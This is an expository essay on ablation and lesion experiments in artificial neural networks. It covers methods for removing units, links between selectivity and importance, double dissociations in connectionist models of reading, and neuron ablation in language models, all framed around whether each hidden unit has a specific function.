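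## Removing single units and recording what is lost

Unlike most pruning, an ablation experiment removes a unit without retraining the remaining weights. The experimenter replaces the unit's activity with a value that carries no information about the input, then runs the test examples again. The rise in error measures the unit's importance. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure works this way, with zero as the replacement value.

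The experimenter can calculate this rise over all the examples or separately for each kind, and Green's argument requires both. His guess about unit 123 is about overall performance, but only the separate results can show the predictable loss of a specific job.

In a language model, a neuron takes a new value at every token, so the experimenter must also decide at which tokens to intervene. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, sets the chosen neurons to zero at every position except the first.

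### Choosing a replacement value

Removing a unit means replacing its activity with some other value, and the choice of value affects the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several methods. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the test inputs. Resample ablation uses the unit's activity on another, randomly chosen input. Their own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

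The methods disagree even about the duplicates network, in which h1, h2 and h3 all copy the input x and the output is min(1, h1 + h2). If x is 0 and 1 equally often, ablating h1 gives:

| Method | Value of h1 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Resample | 0 or 1 at random | 0 or 1 at random | 1 | 0.25 |
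| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Mean and resample ablation do damage even though h2 can stand in for h1, because the replacement value gives the output evidence that x might be 1 when it is 0. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the unit carried. Spoofing may cause the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may create a combination of activities that never occurred in training.

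Setting a unit to zero can also introduce errors by passing a misleading value to the rest of the network. Suppose a unit g is always 1, and the output is x + g − 1, which equals x. Zero ablation lowers every output by 1, although g carries no information about x. Mean ablation leaves g at 1, so the output doesn't change.

Optimal ablation never does more damage than the other three methods. Zero and the mean are both constants, so the best constant does no more damage than either. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random, and the average damage over those picks can't be less than the damage from the best constant. Li and Janson find the best constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the error.

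On the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. So most of the damage the older methods recorded came from the replacement value, not from the loss of information. The components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and the proportions may be different for hidden units.

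Which ablation method does more damage may depend on the network. Zero ablation typically did more damage than mean ablation in GPT-2 small, but *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite in an image classifier.

Zero ablation is the most literal test of Green's guess, because a unit set to zero affects later units no more than a missing unit would. Optimal ablation tests whether the network needs the information the unit carries. The two tests give different results for g, because the network fails when g is set to zero even though g provides no information.

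### Finding out what a unit responds to

Nobody can predict what specifically a network will lose when a unit is removed without some idea of what the unit does. Researchers usually start by looking for inputs that activate it strongly. They run many examples through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, or they generate an input, for instance by gradually changing an image to increase the unit's activity.

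Both methods leave a person to decide what the images have in common. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, automated this step for convolutional networks. A unit in such a network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activity forms a map. Bau and colleagues kept the positions where the unit was in its most active 1 per cent, and used a second network to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appeared, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They then scored each concept:

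match = area where the unit's map and the concept overlap ÷ area that either covers

If a unit's map covers 100 pixels, aeroplanes cover 120 and the overlap is 20, the match score is 20 ÷ 200, or 10 per cent. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score.

They applied this to a network that classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer scored 9 per cent for aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and runways. Despite this low score, the unit detected aeroplanes fairly well. In photographs from another collection, its activity distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

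For text, a language model can write the label. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) does this with a method that Bills and others introduced in 2023. An examiner model describes what seems to activate a neuron, then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

*LINE* (2026) describes another check on labels for image units. A generative model erases the labelled object from a photograph but leaves the rest of the scene, and the unit's activity should fall if the label is right. This too tests what influences the unit, so it doesn't answer Green's question about the unit's own effects. The idle unit h3 in the duplicates network would pass any such test because it copies the input perfectly, even though the output doesn't depend on it.

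### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units with a clear preference matter more than others. They studied three image classifiers, one for handwritten digits, one for small pictures in ten classes, and one for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object. For each unit they calculated

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and *b* is its average for all the other classes. If a unit averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else, its selectivity is 0.8. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

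Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero and compared the resulting increase in error with the units' selectivity. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the ten-class network, so removing more selective units tended to increase error less, though this effect came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They warned that analysing highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

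The selectivity scores measured selectivity for classes, not for features that several classes share. A unit that responded to wheels would be active for cars, lorries and bicycles, so it could get a low score despite being clearly selective for wheels.

They also asked which networks depend most on their units. They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a network could learn the shuffled examples only by memorising them, and then removed units in random order. Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised examples. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

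Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network uses more of its capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect units it depends on. If they are right, a network can depend on many of its units because it has not learned a general solution. This would weaken attempts to justify units by showing that the network depends on them.

Dropout didn't remove this difference. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels tolerated the loss of units up to the fraction that dropout had turned off in training, but their performance fell quickly beyond it. A memorising network could gain this tolerance by making just enough copies of what it had stored.

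### Losses in particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from networks that classified ImageNet objects or 365 kinds of place. They recorded accuracy separately for each class because an average over many classes can hide severe damage to one of them.

One unit in the fifth layer of a network that classifies places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points (23 ÷ 365).

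Removing the bed unit comes close to providing the kind of answer that Green gives for ATTACH-NOUN. Without the unit, the network becomes much worse at recognising the places where people sleep. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

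If an experimenter looks only at the worst-hit of 365 classes, removing any unit will seem to have harmed some class. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random mixtures of units. They rotated the layer's activity so that each new coordinate combined many units, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the activity back. This harmed the worst-hit class less than removing a real unit did, which suggests that the units themselves are specialised.

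Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that selective units tend to matter less to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Green's guess about unit 123 can be right about overall performance even if the unit has a specific function.

Not every unit has such a role. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units were important to most classes, some only to particular classes, and some to none. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth layer during training, the largest losses from removing single units shrank considerably, fewer units matched a recognisable concept, and overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower. Training a network to tolerate missing units may therefore also make it harder to say what any one of them is for.

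### Units matched to visual concepts

Bau and colleagues combined their labels with ablation. They removed units individually from the 512 in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer and found the four whose removal most harmed its recognition of ski resorts. These units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four removed, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent (guessing would give 50 per cent).

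The labels help explain the damage, but Bau and colleagues looked for the damage before they turned to the labels. Someone who knew only that a unit detected trees might have expected its removal to affect forests, but would have had no particular reason to expect an effect on ski resorts. The figure of 64.0 per cent also comes from removing four units together, so it doesn't measure what any one of them contributes.

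In another experiment, Bau and colleagues labelled units before removing them. In a network that generated pictures of churches, they selected the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched the trees in the pictures. When they set these units to zero, trees covered 53.3 per cent less area over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the missing trees had hidden.

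The label predicted this specific loss, which is good evidence that the 20 units together help to draw trees. But the experiment doesn't show why the network needs any particular one of them. A similar generator, trained on pictures of kitchens, had a unit that was usually more active when the picture contained a large window. But the network could also draw windows while that unit was inactive, presumably using other units.

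### Training networks to be less selective

Even if a network relies on its selective units, it might have learned the task equally well without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't settle this, because it removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present. Ablation can also underestimate the importance of selectivity if several units have the same preference. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this may have happened in a 2018 study by Amjad and others, who found no benefit from selectivity when they removed units one at a time but a mild benefit when they removed several at once.

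Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead. Their networks learned to minimise

classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They tried this on a network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6 per cent |
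| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6 per cent |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with ordinary training |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25 per cent.

Training could reduce the penalty by making each unit less selective while leaving the same selectivity in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the most selective weighted combinations of units they could find. The penalty made these combinations less selective too.

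So a network can do the task well with much less class selectivity than training normally produces. Finding a strongly class-selective unit in one successful network is therefore a poor reason to expect a counterpart in another, let alone in a person. The result is weaker evidence against units like the bed detector, because a bed is a feature that several classes share rather than a class itself. Leavitt and Morcos also tested only image classifiers, and they controlled average selectivity across all units, so a few highly selective ones may have remained.

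Selective units may still help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important in the first few passes through the training data.

### Neurons in language models

Researchers now often remove neurons from language models in sets, and the resulting losses can be quite specific. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing neurons chosen for their importance to some language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. That is a small part of a model, but if a task is spread across that many neurons,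 removing one may make little difference.

A unit's label can even fail to predict whether removing the unit will hurt performance. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons that seemed to respond to agents (whoever performs the action in a sentence), then trained the models further and tested how well they identified the roles of words. The medium-sized model's score rose from 5.4 to 11.2 per cent, although the label would lead one to expect a fall. Each figure comes from a single run and the scores were very low to begin with, so the rise may not mean much.

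Some losses occur regardless of which units are removed. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing hidden states that the researchers had linked to grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but removing random ones lowered it almost as much. Without that comparison, the researchers might have concluded that the states they had chosen were where the model stores grammatical information.

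Like super weights, the neurons whose removal does the most damage fail Green's test because everything gets worse without them. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied models that describe pictures. In one model, the same four neurons were critical to the output whatever kind of object the picture showed. Removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that Qwen2.5-72B answered simple factual questions with garbled characters after the removal of three neurons.

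One neuron may also serve several functions. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes suppressing a neuron only while its activity is in the range associated with a particular concept. If a neuron is moderately active for sport and highly active for music, removing it altogether would affect both topics, while suppressing only its high activity should leave sport unaffected. Green's question about such a neuron would need two answers, one for each topic.

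In 2017, Alec Radford and others found a unit in a text-predicting network whose activity tracked whether the text's sentiment was positive or negative. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed this unit in 2019, and according to Leavitt and Morcos, the effects on performance were equivocal. Removing it should have done obvious harm if the network relied on it to recognise sentiment. The label "sentiment" may describe the unit's activity correctly even if the network has other ways to get the same information.

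### Predicting the loss before removing the unit

Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing whether the specific loss from removing a unit can be predicted for units in general. They trained the same kind of place network five times from different random starting weights. For every unit in the fifth layer, they measured how closely its activity matched each of many visual concepts, and removed the unit to find which of the 365 classes lost the most accuracy.

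A simple classifier was trained on the units of three networks to predict the worst-hit class from each unit's concept scores. Its predictions were right for 38.7 per cent of the units in the other two networks. Predictions from each unit's selectivity for the 365 classes were right for 38.1 per cent, and averaging the predictions from several such measures raised the figure only to 39.1 per cent. That is about 200 of 512 units, assuming each network's fifth layer has the usual 256.

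A random guess among 365 classes would be right less than 0.3 per cent of the time, though always naming the class that suffers most often would do somewhat better. The preferences of these units are therefore a good guide to what the network loses without them. The relation also held in networks that were not used to train the classifier.

The test was strict because only the class with the largest loss counted as correct. For the bed unit, "bedroom" would have been wrong, since the loss was larger for youth hostels. But the test was also lenient, because a prediction could be right even if the loss was tiny, and it didn't have to include the size of the loss or the other classes affected. The classifier had also learned from hundreds of earlier ablations, whereas we can predict the effect of removing ATTACH-NOUN just by reading the rule.

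The prediction was wrong for about 61 per cent of the units. Some of these may have had no particular function. Others may have had one that the concepts didn't cover, or the effect of removing them may have been hard to detect because another unit had the same function or later layers compensated.

Researchers might correctly predict more losses by looking at a unit's influence on the output instead of its preferred input. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares two ways to predict the effect of removing a feature, which is a pattern of activity rather than a single unit. One uses probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activity. The other uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the feature. The gradient correctly predicted whether removal would raise or lower the output measure far more often than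 the probes did.

A gradient might correctly predict that removing unit 123 will make a network worse at recognising bedrooms, but this would not show that the unit detects beds.

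## Lesions to groups of units and what deficits show

Brain damage almost never destroys just one neuron. A stroke can kill many millions, and neuropsychologists must infer what the lost tissue did from what the patient can no longer do. Connectionists have copied this method by damaging many units or connections in a network at once. A group of units might pass Green's test even if none of its members does, because a network can still work after losing any one of them but fail in a predictable way after losing all of them.

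### From a deficit to a separate part

In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients with damage to the left frontal lobe who understood speech fairly well but couldn't speak. Carl Wernicke's patients, whose damage was further back, could speak but understood little. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) gives these two groups of patients as the classic example of a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but spares task B and another lesion does the reverse.

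Broca's patients alone would show much less, because speaking might be harder than understanding, in which case damage anywhere could affect speech first. Wernicke's patients make that unlikely, since they kept the supposedly harder ability and lost the easier one. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies traces this reasoning to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed damage to the temporal lobes that impaired discrimination by sight but not by touch. Teuber wanted to see a lesion elsewhere with the opposite effect before concluding that the temporal lobes had a specifically visual function.

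In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes a similar pair of patients with reading problems. KT read every regular word and made-up word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. One explanation is that readers have a store of known words and a separate set of pronunciation rules, and that each patient had lost a different one. The two cases are hard to reconcile with Seidenberg and McClelland's claim that a single process handles all these words. When damaged, Bullinaria's own single-process networks reproduce KT's pattern, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, but not WB's.

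One patient can do better at task A and another at task B because they have different amounts of damage to the same system. Suppose slight damage impairs performance on A, which then declines little with further damage, while performance on B stays high until the damage is severe. A mildly injured patient might then score 60 per cent on A and 90 on B, and a severely injured one 50 on A and 20 on B. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. To rule it out, they look for a pair in which each patient beats the other at one of the tasks, whereas here the mildly injured patient does better at both.

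### The locality assumption

Inferences from deficits also depend on whether the undamaged parts keep working as they did before. In 1994 Martha Farah criticised the assumption that they do, which she called the locality assumption. If it is false, a patient may fail at a task because an undamaged part can't work normally without the damaged one.

One of Farah's examples was a network that she and McClelland had built in 1991 to store the meanings of words. It had 60 visual units, for how things look, and 20 functional units, for what things do or what people use them for. Living things had nearly eight visual features for every functional one, and non-living things had 1.4. Damage to the visual units mostly harmed knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mostly harmed knowledge of non-living things. The network had no separate part for either category, though a neuropsychologist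 might have inferred one for each from these deficits.

Severe damage to the visual units also made the network worse at retrieving the functional features of living things. The functional units were intact, but living things had so few functional features that retrieving them depended on input from the visual units. So the locality assumption failed in this network. It also fails in the backup network described earlier, where hidden unit h2 is inactive until someone removes h1.

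Medler and colleagues distinguish locality from functional localisation, the idea that different parts specialise in different things. Farah's network had specialised parts, since the modellers had assigned some units to visual features and others to functional ones, but damage to one part still affected the other. In his reply to Farah, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, Plaut (1994) rejected her choice of target.

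### Simulating deep dyslexia

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, sometimes replace a word with one related in meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". They also make visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot". One might infer that these patients have two injuries, one to the part that recognises letters and one to the part that stores meanings.

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed in *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991) that a single lesion can produce a mixture of visual and semantic errors. Their network had 28 units for letters, 40 hidden units and 68 units for elements of meaning. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned, so each meaning was a stable attractor. After training the network on 40 short words, Hinton and Shallice cut connections,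 removed units or added noise at various places. Both kinds of error appeared whether they damaged the early or the later stages.

The attractors explain why damage causes both kinds of error. "Cat" and "cot" have similar spellings, so the early layers tend to produce similar rough patterns for them, which the clean-up units must then pull far apart. A little damage can put the pattern for "cat" on the wrong side of the boundary between their attractors, and the network then settles on the meaning of "cot". Damage can also make the network read "cat" as "dog", because the two meanings share many elements and so their attractors are close together.

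Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, tried other designs, and even varied the training procedure and how they scored the answers. Goldsmith cites these simulations to show how little the errors depended on such details. Plaut and Shallice attributed the symptoms of deep dyslexia to four properties: distributed codes for spelling and meaning, learning by gradual reduction of error, attractors for word meanings, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones. None of these is a property of a particular group of units, and we can't tell from a visual error which group was damaged.

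The richness of meanings mattered for a double dissociation between two other patients:

| Patient | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 36 per cent | 55 per cent |
| PW | 67 per cent | 13 per cent |

Each patient reads one kind of word, concrete or abstract, better than the other patient does, so a resource artefact doesn't explain the difference. Plaut and Shallice reproduced this pattern in a network that mapped 32 letter units to 98 meaning units and then to 61 units for speech sounds, with ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer. Removing connections from the letter units to the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, which relied more on clean-up because they have many features.

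Plaut analysed this result in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Both sets of connections help read both kinds of word, so neither is dedicated to one kind. He also compared random lesions of equal severity to the same set of connections, and found that some mainly impaired the reading of concrete words and others that of abstract words. A psychologist who studied only one lesioned network from each extreme could have inferred two separate parts, even though both lesions damaged the same set of connections.

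Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about what to call a module, since the two sets of connections do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. But for Green's question, the name matters less than the difference between the job connections do and the deficit that follows their removal. The clean-up connections correct rough patterns of meaning. Removing them suggests that their job is to read concrete words, which would be a poor description of what they do.

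### Small networks and large ones

Some double dissociations in networks arise because a few units matter too much. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs on all 256 patterns of eight binary digits. It had to copy each pattern, except that it had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. This gave 224 regular patterns and 32 exceptions. They then damaged the network in several ways:

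| Damage | Errors on regular patterns | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all the weights | 0.0 per cent | 96.9 per cent |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0 per cent | 25.0 per cent |

The two removals form a double dissociation, although a single network handles both kinds of pattern. Bullinaria and Chater doubted that this would happen in a larger network, where each unit has less influence, and they confirmed it in a 1995 article. As they added hidden units, they stopped finding lesions that mainly harmed regular patterns, and the network always lost the exceptions first.

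Bullinaria measures a hidden unit's influence by dividing its contribution to an output unit by the sum of all such contributions. With 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, which is possible because positive and negative contributions cancel. Removing one of those units could easily reverse the answer. With 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large. Bullinaria estimates that a modeller may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid such artefacts.

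In a large network, a random lesion therefore acts much like shrinking all the weights. If a fraction *α* of the hidden units survives,

total input after damage ≈ *α* × total input before damage

Suppose an output unit normally receives an input of 10 for a regular item and 5 for an exception, and an answer counts as correct if the input is at least 2.2. The network gets the exception wrong once fewer than 44 per cent of the units survive, but it gets the regular item wrong only when fewer than 22 per cent survive. If 30 per cent survive, it gets the regular item right and the exception wrong. No surviving fraction makes it get the exception right and the regular item wrong.

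Common items are also more robust than rare ones, which can mask this. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that a network for past tenses lost regular verbs more easily than irregular ones, but she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria eventually obtained a double dissociation in a large distributed network by choosing the frequencies carefully and combining two types of damage. For instance, when the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, removing a few hidden units mainly harmed the regular items, while removing many mainly harmed the irregular ones.

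These results make it harder to justify a group of hidden units by the deficit that removing it causes. In Bullinaria's large networks, removing 70 of 100 units may cause a predictable loss, but removing almost any other 70 would cause a similar one. The loss is therefore a reason for having enough units, but not for having those particular 70.

### Comparing deficits with known structure

Medler and colleagues compared the effects of lesions with what the units did in the intact network. Each lesion removed one hidden unit, so the study tests the logic of neuropsychology rather than the effect of damage to groups. They used 20 networks, with the same copying task and numbers of units as Bullinaria and Chater. On average, about five of a network's 16 hidden units mainly affected the exceptions when removed, and four mainly affected the regular patterns. Removing any one of the others harmed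 both about equally or did nothing.

They then examined one network in detail by recording which patterns activated each unit. Ten units coded single digits of the input, three coded the patterns that marked an exception, and three had no recognisable role. Removing any of the three exception units raised errors on exceptions by 31 to 50 percentage points more than errors on regular patterns. Most of the units in this network therefore had an identifiable function, although Bullinaria and Chater had warned that a crucial unit in such a network may have none of its own. The network used bell-shaped activation functions, which respond most strongly to a middling input, and this may have made its units easier to interpret.

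Another of their networks learned the kind of logic problem that Berkeley and others had studied, with nine hidden units. Berkeley had labelled units by their activity without removing any. Medler and colleagues did both. The table gives the number of errors for some of the units, out of 192 arguments with each connective:

| Hidden unit removed | "Or" | "If … then" | "Not both … and" |
|---|---|---|---|
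| Unit 3 | 66 | 67 | 59 |
| Unit 5 | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| Unit 6 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Unit 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 6 comes as close to ATTACH-NOUN as any hidden unit described so far. In the intact network it detected "not both … and", and without it the network failed on all arguments of that form and no others. Unit 8 had no recognisable role and the network did just as well without it, which fits Green's guess about unit 123.

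Removing unit 5 would suggest to a neuropsychologist that it deals only with "if … then", but its activity showed that it was also tuned to "not both … and". Medler and colleagues conclude that a theory based only on the deficits would have got the network's internal structure wrong. In a similar network with ordinary S-shaped activation functions, the deficits were less selective. Two units again formed a double dissociation, between "or" and "not both … and", but removing either also caused at least 150 errors on "if … then".

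Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 affected one or two games.

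Some transistors were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. Calling them *Donkey Kong* transistors would be absurd, because they carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that happen to matter for starting that game. Removing any one of 1,565 other transistors did no harm, but this doesn't prove that the engineers had no reason to include them, since other programs may need them.

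Green can explain what goes wrong without ATTACH-NOUN because he already knows what the rule does. Jonas and Kording started from the failure, which could have resulted from the loss of any of many different functions. Lesions can confirm a function that someone has proposed on other grounds, but they are much less useful for discovering one.

Bergeron's *Functional independence and cognitive architecture* distinguishes the *working* of a part, which is the operation it performs, from its *uses*, which are the abilities that depend on that operation. For example, the working of Broca's area may be to put things in sequence, and its uses may include speech and handling objects. Speech also needs the sounds of words, which another area supplies. Damage to either area impairs speech, so the two areas don't dissociate for that task, but Broca's area could still sequence hand movements if the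 other area stopped working.

Bergeron counts one part as functionally independent of another if it could still do its work when the other did nothing, provided it got suitable input from somewhere. So parts that always fail together can still have separate functions. But this standard is too weak to settle Green's question. Every hidden unit can add up its inputs and apply its activation function whatever the other units do, and nobody doubted that unit 123 could.

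### Dissociations as fallible evidence

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives counterexamples from outside psychology. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the opposite problem, yet both foods go through the same digestive system. Backups can also produce a misleading double dissociation. A person with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, and the double dissociation arises only because each task has a substitute for a different body part.

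Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that chance can also produce a double dissociation. They found apparent cases in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and explained them as the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm tasks A and B equally on average, but the difference between the two scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will leave the score on A more than 20 points above the score on B, and about 23 will do the reverse. Reporting only those cases would make it seem that the network has separate parts for the two tasks.

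Davies accepts that such counterexamples are possible but denies that they refute neuropsychology, since no experiment in any science logically guarantees the theory that explains its results. For him, a double dissociation supports the theory of separate parts if that theory explains the results better than its rivals do, and connectionist models have supplied more rivals. Other evidence can then favour one theory over another. Chater also allows that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it, and he mentions patients who, like WB, can read real words but not made-up ones.

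Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) also expected damage to remain informative about connectionist models, despite the worry that researchers could learn little from damaging less modular systems. They drew on models of spelling whose components were not sharply separated.

This defence works better for neuropsychologists than for someone trying to justify unit 123, because neuropsychologists want to choose between theories of reading, and they can do that without knowing what each neuron contributes. In an artificial network, we can inspect the units directly, repeat the lesion thousands of times and compare it with random damage, so there is less excuse for relying on one striking deficit.

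### Lashley's rats

Karl Lashley's experiments in the 1920s showed that two tasks can depend on the same brain tissue in different ways. Davies quotes Lashley's 1930 report that injury to the area striata, a visual region at the back of the brain, was the only cortical injury that made rats lose the ability to tell brightnesses apart. But destroying either that area or any other area of equal size made them lose the habit of running a maze. The loss of the maze habit depended on the amount of tissue destroyed, a principle Lashley called mass action.

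The difficulty of the task also mattered. Lashley found that losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's performance in a complex maze, while losing up to 50 per cent didn't affect its learned habit in a simpler one. A 30 per cent lesion would therefore impair one task and spare the other, wherever in the cortex it was. Bullinaria's large networks show the same kind of single dissociation, in which damage impairs performance on exceptions as it did on the complex maze.

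The neuropsychologist Jack Orbach brought up Lashley in "Do Wires Model Neurons?", the first commentary on Green's article in *Psycoloquy*. The commentary appeared on 15 April 1998, the day after the article. Green replied a week later in "Lashley's Lesson Is Not Germane".

Green has a point if the issue is what a unit stands for, since Lashley's rats had neurons whether or not any particular neuron was necessary for running a maze. But Lashley's results are relevant to Green's demand that every theoretical entity have a specific job. If any sufficiently large piece of cortex can support the maze habit, no particular piece has the job of storing it, and neither does any neuron in that piece. Green would still accept those neurons as theoretical entities.

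### Groups of units in language models

In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and others adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain, and used it to look for groups of units in 18 language models. They gave the models ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words, then chose the units that responded most selectively to the sentences. Silencing these units caused severe deficits on language tests, whereas silencing the same number of randomly chosen units did not.

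Matching the number of units may not make this comparison fair. Units that respond strongly to sentences may also be more active in general, so silencing them could disturb the model more than silencing random units would. A stricter control would match the size of the disturbance, as the MambaVision study did for blocks of layers.

Poor language scores after such a lesion don't show whether the group is specific to language either, because a model that can't process sentences will fail most other tests that use them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* rules out general damage fairly well, because removing neurons important for language hardly affected other domains. To complete a double dissociation, researchers would also need a group whose removal harms another domain and spares language. AlKhamissi and others looked for groups specialised in reasoning and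 in understanding other people, and found them in some models but not in others.

Daria Kryvosheieva and others used a similar method in 2025 to find the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English. Different types of agreement, such as between a verb and its subject or between "these" and a plural noun, relied on overlapping sets of units. This overlap gives researchers some reason to treat agreement as a single function of the model, and they couldn't have found it by looking at one unit's response to one type of sentence.

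AlKhamissi and others also report that activity in the language-selective units matched recordings from the human language system better than activity in random units did. This bears only loosely on Green's question about the mind, because it suggests that the group as a whole has something in common with a brain system but doesn't show whether any one unit has a counterpart there.

### Justifying a group without justifying its members

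We can justify a group of units even if no single unit in it is necessary. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six units that together make a vowel follow "an". We can say what this group is for and predict what goes wrong without it, which is what Green asked for.

Damage from removing a group of units doesn't show that every unit in it contributes to the output. In the duplicates network, the output turns off whether we remove just h1 and h2 or also remove the idle unit h3. We can exclude h3 by requiring that no smaller part of the group produce the same loss when removed. The pair h1 and h2 passes this test, but the group of three fails because removing the pair is enough to turn off the output.

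Sometimes many groups pass. Suppose each element of the meaning of "cat" needs input from at least four of the word's five middle units. The network can lose any one of the five, but losing any two wipes out the meaning. All ten possible pairs therefore pass, and each unit belongs to four of them. It is more sensible to posit the set of five, with the rule that four are enough, than to posit ten "cat" parts. We find this set and its rule by looking at how the units connect to the meaning as well as at the lesions.

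In a large network like Bullinaria's, so many groups of units would pass the test that listing them would be pointless. We could instead justify a claim about quantity, such as that the network needs at least 44 per cent of its units to handle exceptions. Green could fairly reply that this is no better than learning that revolutions involve 72 of something. The "an" units are a better case for the connectionist because removing six random units usually makes almost no difference, so the explanation has to mention those six.

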